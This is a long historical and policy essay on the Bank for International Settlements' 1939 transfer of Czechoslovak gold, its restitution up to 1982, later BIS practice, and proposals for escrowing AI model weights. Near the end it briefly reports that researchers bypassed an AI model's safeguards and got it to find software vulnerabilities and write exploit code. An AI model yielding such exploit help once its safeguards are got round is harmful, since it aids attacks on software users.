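This was more than a quarter of everything the Reichsbank had delivered. The mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates, so the BIS could not have recognised them by sight. The inquiries the BIS had promised in 1939 were meant to detect dealings between enemies, not stolen gold. But it knew that Germany had occupied the Netherlands and Belgium, so it had good reason to ask about the gold anyway.

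The BIS also went on accepting German gold until less than four weeks before Germany surrendered. On 12 April 1945, the Reichsbank made 1.5 tonnes available to it in Konstanz, a German town beside the Swiss border, as an advance on that year's interest. The Swiss authorities refused to let the gold into the country, so the BIS left it in Konstanz under its own name, where it remained blocked until 1948.

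The Netherlands had lost out twice. The Reichsbank was supposed to be paying the Dutch central bank's dividend out of interest it owed the BIS, and some of the gold with which the Reichsbank settled its accounts there had come from the Dutch central bank's own reserves. The BIS had taken the gold as a creditor, on its own account, or as a banker for the Reichsbank, rather than as a custodian obeying a customer, and the Dutch and Belgian banks had given it no order.

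The BIS let the investigators examine its books and agreed on 13 May 1948 to return 3,740 kilograms of gold. In exchange, Britain, France and the United States gave up all further claims against it over looted gold, both for themselves and for the other governments concerned. The BIS no longer had enough of the Reichsbank's bars to return the full amount, because it had passed most of them on to the central banks of Romania, Yugoslavia, Bulgaria, Portugal and Switzerland. On 24 June it handed over the 232 bars it still had and made up the rest with 954 kilograms of its own gold in London.

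## How did Czechoslovakia recover its gold, and why did it take until 1982?

Czechoslovakia recovered a little over half of the gold it had lost to Germany. It received 6.1 tonnes in 1948 and 18.4 tonnes in February 1982, both from a commission that the United States, Britain and France had set up to return looted gold. The commission took until 1958 to settle the country's share. The United States then held up the rest for 24 years because Czechoslovakia had nationalised American-owned property and had not paid for it.

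### The gold pool

At the end of the war American troops found looted gold from several countries in a salt mine at Merkers, Germany. Bar numbers were of limited use in returning it, because the Germans had melted down many of the bars and some of the gold was missing. The Allies therefore decided to pool whatever they recovered and divide it in proportion to each country's losses. They wrote this into the Paris reparation agreement of January 1946, which Czechoslovakia and seventeen other countries signed.

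On 27 September 1946 the three governments set up the Tripartite Commission for the Restitution of Monetary Gold to judge the claims and distribute the gold. Each government had one commissioner, and the commission's statute, which Michálek summarises, required unanimous decisions. Any of the three governments could therefore stop a delivery by refusing to sign, while the ten countries that claimed gold had no vote.

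According to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, the pool began with more than $260 million of gold recovered in Germany. Switzerland added 51.5 tonnes in 1947, and smaller amounts came from Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the BIS. The recognised claims were much larger than the pool, so each country was to get about 65 per cent of the amount recognised, according to the U.S. State Department's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997).

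The BIS had held Czechoslovakia's gold as a banker, but the three governments were closer to trustees, since a treaty specified whom the gold was for and how to divide it. In 1980, Britain referred to each member's "trustee obligations to the other signatories" in a note printed in that year's Senate Finance Committee hearing record, *Unpaid Claims of U.S. Citizens Against Czechoslovakia*.

### Proving that the order was forced

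The commission had good reason to be strict, because every kilogram it recognised for one country left less for the others. A claimant country had to prove that the gold had been part of its currency reserve and that Germany had stolen it or obtained it by an illegal transfer. In March 1947 the commission gave Czechoslovakia seven weeks to produce twelve sets of translated documents. Czechoslovakia applied on the last day, and the first papers it sent were unsigned and incomplete.

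The claim had four main parts:

| Gold claimed | Fine gold (kg) |
|---|---|
| Held through the BIS in London | 23,087 |
| "Sudeten gold" | 14,536 |
| Coins taken from Prague in June 1940 | 6,376 |
| Bars held by the Škoda works and the arms maker Zbrojovka | 1,009 |
| Total | 45,008 |

In 1955 the Czechoslovak finance ministry gave a slightly higher total of 45,483 kilograms. The figure for the Sudeten gold supports Durden's 14.5 tonnes, so the 13.3 tonnes that Czechoslovakia listed bar by bar were apparently only part of that gold.

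According to the ministry's report, the BIS held 28,309 kilograms of gold in London for the National Bank in March 1939, 5,222 more than the National Bank ordered it to transfer. The remainder is almost certainly the 5.2 tonnes that the BIS shipped to Bern and Amsterdam that August. Czechoslovakia did not list this gold among its losses, which suggests that Germany never got it.

For the gold held through the BIS, the Czechoslovak government relied mainly on Malík's letter from Paris. In May 1948 one of its representatives, Jaromír Hollmann, told the commission's technical adviser that the National Bank had quietly informed the British embassy in Prague that the order was forced. The finance ministry later wrote that Prague had confidentially asked the British not to carry out the order, and that the BIS itself had doubted whether the National Bank was acting freely. The government made these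 statements years after the transfer and had a claim to press, but they fit Blaazer's account of a warning from Prague. Britain, as a member of the commission, could also have checked Hollmann's story in its own files.

The commission also asked whether Czechoslovakia had lost everything it claimed. The Reichsbank had paid for 12.8 tonnes of the London gold, and the commission wanted proof that the money had been spent on imports for Germans. It wrote that the payments had allowed the National Bank to meet its obligations from its own resources. Hollmann objected sharply to "allowed", because the Germans had been running the bank. The question was fair in accounting terms, since goods that reached Czech households would have reduced the loss, but the commission gave a lot of weight to paperwork produced under occupation.

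Some of the commission's later questions are harder to defend. In 1948 it asked about the monetary effects of the Sudetenland "rejoining" Czechoslovakia, although the Allies had declared the Munich agreement void. In 1950 it asked about £10 million that Britain had made available in 1938, which the Czechoslovaks said had nothing to do with the claim. Their delegate left thinking the commission was stalling. In November 1951 its chairman, Ronald Wingate, told two Czechoslovak experts to expect a decision by mid-1952, but said the three governments would decide the date of any delivery.

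### How much of the claim did the commission accept?

The commission finished its investigations in 1958. On 13 June Britain informed Czechoslovakia in a note that its share would be another 18,433 kilograms. With the 1948 delivery, this brought the total to 24.5 tonnes. At 65 per cent of the recognised claim, that total implies a claim of roughly 38 tonnes.

The commission gave its rulings on each part of the claim in a confidential report to the three governments in 1971. The report is listed in an inventory at the Archives diplomatiques, the French foreign ministry's archive. The commission opened its files only when it disbanded in September 1998, according to RFE/RL's *Nazi Gold Commission Disbands* (1998). But the totals show that it accepted the claim to most of the gold held through the BIS. The rest of the claim came to about 22 tonnes, less than Czechoslovakia was awarded even after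 the reduction to 65 per cent. Even if the commission accepted all of that, it must also have accepted at least 15 of the 23 tonnes held through the BIS.

The commission's definition of monetary gold helps to explain this, because it covered a country's currency reserves wherever they were, including gold at "another financial institution in its territory or abroad". By that definition, the London gold was part of Czechoslovakia's reserve, although the account was in the BIS's name. By recognising the London gold, the commission must also have accepted that Germany had taken it illegally, even though the National Bank's directors had signed the order.

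It is less clear which seven or so tonnes the commission rejected. The coins and the Škoda and Zbrojovka bars total about that much, but the coins were the plainest case of theft, so their rejection seems unlikely. The commission may instead have deducted the 7.1 tonnes that Slovakia's wartime central bank had built up in Switzerland and that Czechoslovakia had recovered in 1947.

### Why the United States would not sign

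Czechoslovakia began nationalising property in 1945, and by 1948 the state owned almost the whole economy. Americans lost land, businesses, bank accounts and pensions. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Czechoslovakian Claims Settlement Act* (1981), President Truman ordered in 1948 that the United States keep the remaining Czechoslovak gold until Czechoslovakia paid fair compensation.

The Treasury also blocked Czechoslovak steel mill equipment in the United States and sold it in 1954, raising about $8.5 million for the claimants. By 1962 an American claims commission had upheld 2,630 claims, worth $72.6 million plus $41.0 million in interest, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Completed Programs*.

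The two governments reached a provisional settlement in the early 1960s and another in 1974. Under the second, Czechoslovakia would have paid $20.5 million, most of it over twelve years. The State Department called this a 40 per cent settlement, and Senator Bob Dole called it 20 cents on the dollar. Both figures are defensible, because the State Department counted the steel money and left out interest, while Dole compared the new money with everything still owed. Congress rejected the deal and, in the Trade Act of 1974, barred the release of the gold until it had approved a better one.

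Robert Barry of the State Department told the Senate Finance Committee in September 1980 that the United States had "stood in the way" of France returning the gold, because agreeing to release it would have reduced American bargaining leverage. France had settled its own claims by 1950 and was ready to hand the gold over in 1954. Britain, which had its own claims, was less eager. Its 1964 settlement with Prague was to take effect only when Czechoslovakia received the gold.

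The price of gold helps explain why the stalemate lasted so long. At the official price of $35 an ounce, the 18.4 tonnes of gold were worth about $21 million, far less than the Americans were asking, so Prague had little reason to pay to get the gold back. Michálek (2019), in *The American Congress and Czechoslovak Monetary Gold, 1980–1981*, reports that the gold was worth $98 million by June 1974 and $402 million by October 1980.

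The higher price also led members of Congress to propose selling the gold. In May 1980 Representative Lester Wolff introduced a bill giving the two governments 60 days to reach a settlement. If they failed, the Treasury would sell the Czechoslovak gold in New York, invest the proceeds and pay the claimants from the income. Czechoslovakia would get the proceeds once the claimants had their money. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan backed a similar plan in the Senate.

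France replied that the gold had immunity and that the United States had no claim to it. Britain made its remark about trustee obligations in its own protest against the plan. The State Department's lawyers agreed that a sale would break the Paris agreement, and the Treasury warned that a sale might make foreign central banks less willing to keep assets in the United States. Lawyers for the claimants answered that the three governments had to agree unanimously only on each country's share, and that the United States could retaliate because Czechoslovakia had itself broken international law.

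### Was the commission a neutral custodian?

The Americans had a serious case for withholding the gold. Prague accepted in principle that it owed compensation, but after more than thirty years most of the larger claimants had received only a small part of their awards. Many were elderly, and Senator Harrison Schmitt spoke for one, Paul Bencoe, who was 82. If the United States had released the gold in 1958, it would have had little leverage left to make Prague pay. Withholding the gold also kept it from being spent, and Czechoslovakia eventually got its share in metal worth many times more than in 1948.

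But Czechoslovakia had never pledged the gold as security for these debts. The Paris agreement required the three governments to return it in proportion to wartime losses, and the nationalisations were unrelated to those losses. Some congressmen argued in 1981 that the gold belonged to the people of Czechoslovakia and not to their communist government. That might have been a reason for a trustee to wait for a change of government, but the United States was asking for money.

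The commission was slow to judge claims but apparently fair, since it recognised most of what Czechoslovakia's communist government asked for during the Cold War. It did not protect the gold as a neutral custodian should, because it let the United States, one of its members, use the gold to win a separate dispute. The commission kept gold it had already decided to return, whereas the BIS had released gold despite having reason to doubt the order. The commission's unanimity rule gave Britain and France grounds to object when Congress wanted to sell the gold, but it also let the United States block delivery alone.

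Albania also had to wait for its gold. Britain wanted it as payment of an International Court of Justice judgment over a British warship, and Italy had a competing claim. Albania did not receive its main payment until October 1996.

### The exchange in Zurich

Serious negotiations began in March 1981. The American negotiator, Rozanne Ridgway, asked for $105.1 million, the full value of the awards with interest, less the steel money. Her counterpart, Jaroslav Žantovský, at one point returned to the 1974 figure of $20.5 million. By 17 July they had settled on $81.5 million in a single payment, and Czechoslovakia had dropped its demand for better trade terms in return. Supporters of the settlement in Congress said that the threat to sell the gold had helped persuade Prague.

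Neither government wanted to hand over its part first, so the Swiss Bank Corporation in Zurich acted as escrow agent. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Czechoslovak Socialist Republic* (1982), signed on 29 January, the commission was to send the bank 10,397 kilograms of gold in coins and 8,003 in bars, and Czechoslovakia was to deposit the money there. The bank could release the gold and the money only at the same moment, with representatives of both governments present and consenting. If the exchange fell through, it had to return the gold to New York and London and the money to Czechoslovakia. Neither government could change these instructions alone. The bank had much less discretion than Beyen had in 1939.

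The exchange took place in February 1982. The original American claimants received 73 per cent of their awards including interest, or about 114 per cent of the principal. Poland, Romania and China had settled similar claims for about 40 per cent of principal, so the gold had been effective leverage.

Czechoslovakia had now recovered 24.5 of the 45.5 tonnes it said it had lost, or 54 per cent. Austria got back 64 per cent of the gold that Germany took in 1938. Czechoslovakia did not recover the rest because the pool was too small and the commission had rejected parts of its claim. The American block therefore delayed the return of the gold but did not reduce the amount.

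Czechoslovakia had also considered suing the BIS for the London gold. In its 1955 report, the finance ministry held the BIS responsible but saw almost no chance of winning. The time limit for suing might have expired. A Swiss court was also unlikely to rule against a bank in such a case, and the court might not accept that the state bank had inherited the old National Bank's claim. The party leadership considered a plan to press the BIS anyway, but nothing came of it.

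The claim did not include the nearly 27 tonnes of gold that the National Bank had held in its own name at the Bank of England, because Britain had kept that gold from Germany. During the war the Czechoslovak government in exile gave Britain control of it. Instead of returning the gold to Prague, Britain later paid about £8 million for it, which Czechoslovakia spent on British goods.

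## What has the BIS changed since, and would the changes have stopped the 1939 order?

In July 1944, at the Bretton Woods conference on the post-war monetary system, the Allied governments recommended closing the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to the BIS, they thought it would have nothing useful to do once the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had opened. That account is probably favourable to the BIS, since several of the delegations came from countries whose gold Germany had looted.

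The BIS was never closed. European central bankers lobbied to keep it, and its board began meeting again in December 1946. In November 1947 France, Italy and the Benelux countries set up a scheme to offset what they owed one another, and asked the BIS to run the technical side. By early 1948 governments had dropped the resolution. There is no sign that anyone asked the BIS, in return for staying open, to change how it handled customers' orders. Closing it would have punished its past conduct, but the next custodian would still have had no rule for an order signed under threat.

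### Archives, members and shares

On 7 April 1997 the BIS board decided to open the bank's archives. The BIS (1997) announced in May that researchers could see the main wartime files starting in July, and documents more than thirty years old starting in early 1998. Andrew Crockett, who then ran the BIS, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*, 1997) that the public had a right to know what the archives contained. He also said that people might never learn where about three tons of the Reichsbank's wartime gold had come from, and that he could not rule out Jewish owners.

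The archives have been very useful to historians, but a thirty-year rule would have released the order of 18 March 1939 only in 1969. Knowing that historians will one day read his files may make a manager more careful, but fear of exposure would probably not have stopped Beyen, who was defending his decision to a newspaper within ten weeks.

From 1994 the BIS also widened its membership and its board. On 13 September that year the Federal Reserve and the central banks of Japan and Canada took part in a board meeting together for the first time. The BIS's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) lists 63 member central banks and, as of April 2026, eighteen directors, including the central bank governors of Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

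The founders still have the strongest position on the board. Under the present statutes, last amended in 2016, the governors from Belgium, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and the United States have permanent seats and jointly appoint a seventh director. The board can elect up to eleven more by a two-thirds majority. It makes ordinary decisions by simple majority, and the chair breaks ties. Changing the statutes requires two-thirds of the board and a majority of the six permanent members, so any three of the six could block a new article on orders given under coercion.

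A more representative board would not have helped in March 1939, because Beyen never asked the board. The Czech National Bank is a member without a board seat, as its predecessor was. Fournier wanted to hold the gold until the directors next met. Today they could vote within a day or so, because the board can now decide by videoconference or by correspondence, unless five directors ask for a meeting. But the statutes don't require the management to bring a disputed order to the board.

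The end of private shareholding would have made even less difference, because private owners had never been able to vote and so could not have influenced Beyen. Some of the original shares had ended up with private investors, and on 8 January 2001 the BIS cancelled their registrations and bought the shares back at 16,000 Swiss francs each. Only central banks, or institutions the board appoints in their place, can now own shares.

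The terms of that buy-back contain a rule that would have been useful in 1939. If there is "any doubt" about who is entitled to the compensation for a share, the BIS may put the money in escrow until the claimants establish their rights. The BIS applied this procedure to sums of 16,000 francs, but its statutes have no such procedure for a central bank's gold.

### Managers, lawyers and auditors

The shareholders abolished Beyen's post, the presidency, in June 2005, and a general manager now runs the bank under the board's supervision. He is advised by an executive committee, which includes the general counsel, the bank's chief lawyer. In 1939 Auboin wanted to wait, but Beyen could ignore him. A general manager can still overrule his committee, but he would find it harder to do so without hearing a legal opinion first.

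The BIS also has internal controls. Its legal service and risk managers check that banking operations comply with the bank's rules. An internal audit unit reports to a committee of the board, and an outside firm audits the accounts. Staff and outsiders can anonymously report suspected breaches of the rules.

Auditors would have found nothing wrong with the March transfer, because the signatures were genuine and the records accounted for every bar. The anonymous channel might have given someone at the National Bank a safer way to warn Basel than a telegram. But the channel is meant for reporting breaches of the BIS's own rules, and the BIS broke none of them by obeying a coerced order.

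Of these changes, the compliance staff are the most likely to have made a difference. An order to pay an occupying power's central bank would alarm almost any compliance officer today, and he could hold it for a few days while he asked questions. In March 1939, a few days would have kept the gold in London until the board met. Whether he did hold the order would depend on his judgement and on internal policies that the BIS does not set out in its statutes or annual report.

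### What the statutes and immunities now provide

The central rule has hardly changed. Article 23 of the statutes still lets the BIS hold gold for central banks "transferable on their order". The same phrase, then in Article 24, supported Beyen in 1939. No article deals with orders given under duress or rival claims to speak for the same central bank.

The definitions in Article 56 would, if anything, have favoured the Germans. The article defines a central bank as the institution "to which has been entrusted" the regulation of a country's currency and credit, and its governor as the person who directs it, subject to his board or "other competent authority". It does not require that authority to be lawful. A country can be a sovereign state or a monetary zone within one, and the second description would fit the German protectorate of Bohemia and Moravia quite well. Under this wording, the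 BIS could have kept treating the occupied National Bank as the same customer.

Article 54 is more promising because it lets a central bank or shareholder in dispute with the BIS over the meaning of the statutes go to the arbitral tribunal created at The Hague in 1930. The tribunal's president can order provisional measures before the case is decided. The Bank of France could have argued that "their order" means an order freely given, and asked the president to order that the gold stay where it was, but it would have had to apply within days. The statutes already had an arbitration clause in 1939, and neither the French nor the British used it in time.

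The immunities from the 1930s remain in force, and the BIS notes that many more governments have joined the Brussels Protocol since the original sixteen signed it. Its headquarters agreement with Switzerland, signed in 1987 and amended in 2003, and Article 55 of the statutes have added protection against courts:

| What the rules protect | Protection | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The BIS itself | Immunity from lawsuits | The BIS waives it, or a contractual counterparty sues over a banking transaction |
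| The BIS's own assets | Immunity from seizure and freezing | A final judgment in such a case |
| Customers' deposits | Immunity from seizure and freezing | The BIS expressly agrees beforehand |
| Its buildings in Switzerland | Swiss officials may not enter | The BIS consents |

The deposits have the widest protection, but only the BIS, not the customer, can agree to lift it. The French in 1939 wanted a Swiss court to rule on the gold. Today such a court could not freeze a deposit without the BIS's consent, and a contractual counterparty would have to bring the case. In 1939 that would have been the National Bank, where Müller was stationed. An exile such as Malík would have had great difficulty getting a hearing.

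Article 25 of the headquarters agreement leaves Switzerland free to take "all appropriate safeguards" for its own security. The Swiss government must contact the BIS as soon as it can to decide on the measures jointly, and the article does not override the older treaties. Article 25 would have protected Czechoslovakia poorly, because Swiss ministers could have decided in March 1939 that letting the Reichsbank have the gold was the safest course for a small country bordering Germany.

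### Suspending Russia

The BIS's recent conduct suggests that its practice has changed more than its statutes. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank. A spokesperson said the suspension covered all BIS services, meetings and other activities, according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022), a Reuters report. Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022) reports that the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would "not be an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented".

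A press report reposted by Regtech Africa says economists had been unsure whether the sanctions would cut Russia off from its accounts at the BIS. The sanctions stopped banks in the United States and Europe from dealing with the Russian central bank, but the BIS has treaty immunity from government restrictions. Either its lawyers concluded that some of the sanctions applied to it, or it chose to act as if they did.

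Ukraine's central bank, which is not a member of the BIS, had also asked for the suspension. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* places the decision after this appeal, but the timing does not prove that the appeal caused it.

The statutes have no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and it is unclear whether the board or the management took the decision. The BIS still listed the Russian central bank as a member in its 2025/26 annual report, four years later, and there is no sign that it has restored the bank's access or given Russian deposits to anyone else. It seems to have left a customer's assets where they were, a middle course that Beyen did not take.

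The Russian case differs from the Czechoslovak one because the BIS acted against the invader's own account. The same policy could still protect an occupied country. If soldiers forced a central bank to send its reserves to a bank under sanctions, the BIS could refuse because the recipient was sanctioned, without having to prove that anyone had been threatened.

### Who signs for Afghanistan?

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the U.S. Treasury (2022), the bank lost access to its accounts around the world because nobody was certain who could authorise transactions. So custodians stopped paying out, which is what the French had wanted the BIS to do in 1939.

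Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act lets the State Department certify who has authority over a foreign central bank's property. The department certified two people to act jointly, and they set up a Swiss foundation, the Fund for the Afghan People. The US government licensed the transfer of $3.5 billion to the fund, which opened an account at the BIS. *Afghan Fund*, an article by the Swiss development organisation Alliance Sud, explains that President Biden wanted half of the money abroad so that victims of the 11 September attacks could not have it frozen.

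The BIS (2022) said it would provide banking services, carry out the trustees' instructions and comply with sanctions, but take no part in the fund's decisions. It was also acting as a banker in 1939, but now a foundation stands between the bank and the people the money is meant for, and the foundation's trustees have to consider those people's interests.

The foundation's board consists of two Afghan economists, a US government representative and a Swiss government representative. All four must agree before it pays anything out, according to SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. The United States can therefore block any payment, as it blocked the Czechoslovak gold for 24 years. It also says it will not support returning the money to Da Afghanistan Bank until that bank shows it is free of political interference, has proper controls against money laundering and terrorist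 financing, and accepts outside monitoring.

The Taliban government condemned the transfer as illegal and oppressive. It said that the central bank had already shown it was independent and open to monitoring, and that the United States had acted before its talks with the Taliban were finished.

The Afghan Fund has been better at preserving its money than at using it. It held $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up from $3.94 billion a year earlier. Alliance Sud found that the money was still unused after two years, and the trustees are unlikely to have spent much since, because they did not approve a disbursement policy until 16 June 2026, almost four years after the fund's creation (Afghan Fund 2026). They approved it at a meeting originally planned for autumn 2025 (Afghan Fund 2025).

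In both 1939 and 2022 a stronger power effectively chose who could sign for a weaker country's central bank. Germany did it by controlling the Czechoslovak bank's directors, and the United States by certifying two other people to sign for the Afghan bank. Germany spent the Czechoslovak gold, while the Afghan money is still there and has grown. But how well a certification rule works depends on the government that applies it. If the British Foreign Office had had the power to certify signatories in March 1939, it might well have certified the officials in Prague to avoid irritating Germany.

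### Leaving mBridge

The mBridge project raises the question of how far the BIS will go to avoid trouble over sanctions, though it is less relevant to custody because the BIS was not holding anyone's assets. mBridge is a shared platform on which central banks can make cross-border payments in digital currencies they issue. The BIS developed it with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, and Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. According to the BIS, observers included the central banks of France, Italy and Israel.

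In October 2024, just after a summit in Russia of the BRICS group of emerging economies, the BIS said it was leaving the mBridge platform. OMFIF's *Central banks’ role in ring-fencing mBridge* (2024) describes the fear that China or the Emirates, both BRICS members, could pass the technology to Russia and Iran. Agustín Carstens, then the BIS's general manager, denied any political motive. Zawya reported him as saying that after four years of work the partners could continue without the BIS, but also that the platform was many years from being ready to operate.

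These two explanations do not fit together well. Gallucci (2024) thinks politics played a part, and quotes Carstens telling another audience that the BIS could not directly support a BRICS project because "we cannot operate with countries that are subject to sanctions". That would be a reason to keep Russia out of mBridge, but Russia was not one of its partners. Carstens may have told the truth about the project's stage of development and still been glad that the BIS was leaving.

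The platform grew quickly without the BIS. By January 2026 it had processed more than 4,000 payments worth $55.5 billion, according to Atlantic Council figures in ARY News' *mBridge*. *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in June a Chinese central bank official put the total from June 2024 to the end of 2025 at nearly 500 billion yuan, or $69 billion. About 95 per cent of it was in digital yuan. The Bank of Mongolia has also joined as a full member. Carstens underestimated how soon the platform could be used, and the BIS gave up a say in how the platform's members run it.

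### Creditors in the Swiss courts

The BIS has been much firmer with private creditors. American hedge funds seeking repayment of about $1 billion in Argentine debt tried to collect from the Argentine central bank's deposits in Basel, and lost an appeal to Switzerland's highest court. MercoPress' *Hedge funds targeting Argentina miss the target* (2012) reports that they also asked the Swiss government to intervene. The government refused in October 2012, saying that Swiss authorities had no role in managing foreign central banks' assets at the BIS.

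In a more recent case involving ordinary Swiss banks, the Federal Supreme Court refused on 29 January 2026 to let the European Union seize Syrian money to recover unpaid loans (Anthonioz, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court Denies EU’s Request to Attach Syrian Funds*). The EU had already won judgments against Syria in the EU's General Court and the English High Court. According to CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre, anyone seeking to seize a foreign state's assets in Switzerland must meet three conditions beyond the usual ones.

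So foreign states have some protection even at a commercial bank in Geneva. They have more at the BIS, because a creditor would also need the BIS's consent. This immunity helps a country protect its reserves from a hedge fund, but it would also hinder an exiled government trying to stop an occupier from emptying an account, because it applies to both kinds of claim.

### Compliance or alignment with the strongest members?

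On a favourable reading, the BIS now complies responsibly with the law. It cannot judge every war or coup, so it lets governments decide who is under sanctions and who may sign, and carries out its customers' instructions within those limits. It would also struggle to do otherwise, since it needs banks and markets in countries that impose sanctions. In the Russian case, this meant refusing services to the central bank of an invader that was still an important member, which the BIS did not do in 1939.

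Critics can answer that "applicable" sanctions are in practice those imposed by countries that can make the BIS comply. All six countries with permanent seats took part in the measures against Russia. The American government chose the signatories for the Afghan money. It is hard to imagine the BIS treating any sanctions against the Federal Reserve as applicable, whatever the United States had done. On this reading, the BIS protects weaker countries from private creditors and from governments that its leading members oppose, but not from the leading members themselves.

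The evidence does not settle the matter, because in each of these cases complying with sanctions also pleased the strongest members. mBridge is the closest to an exception, because China has a seat on the board and wanted the project to continue, but China lost no deposits and kept the platform. A better test would be a case where a permanent member took over another country's central bank and the other five could not agree on sanctions.

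Czechoslovakia in March 1939 was almost exactly that case. Germany had a permanent place on the board, and no government had imposed sanctions on the Reichsbank. Britain's freeze on Czechoslovak accounts did not cover the BIS's gold. A general manager following today's policy would have found no applicable sanction on 20 March and could still have carried out the order.

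## What would a custodian of AI weights hold, and how does that differ from holding gold?

A custodian of AI weights would hold a very large computer file, perhaps encrypted. Most states that use a leading AI model do not have this file. They send requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers, and the developer or its government can cut off their access. Weight escrow would give these states a backup, because a third party would already hold the weights when access ended.

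### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to restrict access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. These included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

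The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went back first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for foreign partners.

The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in that result. A foreign government relying on Fable 5 had no say in the matter and no copy of the model, so whether Anthropic was right made little difference to it.

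The government intervened again two weeks after the order. At its request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, and a broad launch waited for the administration's approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law behind it. Its author, Adam Conner, is a critic of the administration, but he accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. His later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), notes that the government has not published its framework for new models, and that it is unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer may be unable to deposit weights abroad at all. Even without such a rule, a developer would have had only the three days between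 Fable 5's release and the order to deposit its weights.

Central bankers had complained about access before June. In April, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel said all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos technology, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* quotes Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey as saying Anthropic was willing to let British banks try the model, but this had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

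The people who lost access in June were customers and invited partners, not states with treaty rights, so the episode shows how quickly access can end but not how a government would treat a formal promise to another state. Governments may well make such promises. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most countries will reject binding rules on dangerous AI unless the same agreement gives them access to the technology. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and which many poorer countries think never delivered enough. A state disappointed by that treaty would have reason to want a third party to hold the weights before it signed an agreement on AI.

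### What people have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for the BIS, or any central bank, to hold model weights. The idea Stauffacher borrows from banking is shared international rules for only the largest and riskiest institutions. He prefers to give countries access through open-weight models, which anyone can download, and regional computing centres. *A Mythos moment* (2026), a BIS staff bulletin, treats the new models as both a cyber risk and a tool for defence. It says the risk depends partly on who has access to the best tools and the computing power to run them.

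The most detailed discussion of escrow is about something other than weights. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to place money, other assets or computing power with an independent third party. The United States would lose them if it broke its promise. They see three difficulties:

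- **When to return the assets.** If the United States got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in a country where the United States has little control, while letting it use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the promise failed.
- **How much to deposit.** A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.
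- **How to stop theft.** A country strong enough to threaten its rivals might also be strong enough to take its deposit back by force, though the holder could try to destroy it first.

A developer that deposits AI weights keeps its own copy, so it does not need the deposit back, and nobody has to agree on a return date. But losing the deposit would be a weaker punishment than losing money or chips, since the developer could go on using the model and would lose only its exclusive control. Weight escrow is therefore better at securing access for the beneficiaries than at disciplining the developer.

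Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a plan closer to weight escrow, in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train an advanced model together. Users in the participating countries could reach it through a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer access to it there. Belfield compares the transfer to an enrichment plant sending low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensed organisations to stop them copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into the model.

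Under this plan the weights would already be abroad when a dispute began, which is what a beneficiary needs most. But the licensed organisations would be users of the model, not neutral custodians, and Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. The plan is also meant for allies, so few of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the major international initiatives on governing AI would qualify. A UN advisory body on AI counted these countries, most of them in the Global South, in a 2024 report that Stauffacher cites.

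The uranium comparison also fails when it comes to detecting theft. Inspectors can find missing fuel by measuring what remains, but checking the stored weights would not reveal that someone had copied them, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

Any plan for a neutral custodian depends on finding one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all the major powers would trust to inspect AI development, and proposes building the rules into AI chips instead.

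### What exactly would the developer deposit?

Weights are only part of what a customer uses. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish a model, which is the trained network and its weights, from a system, which adds components such as a user interface and safety filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI programs that block dangerous requests.

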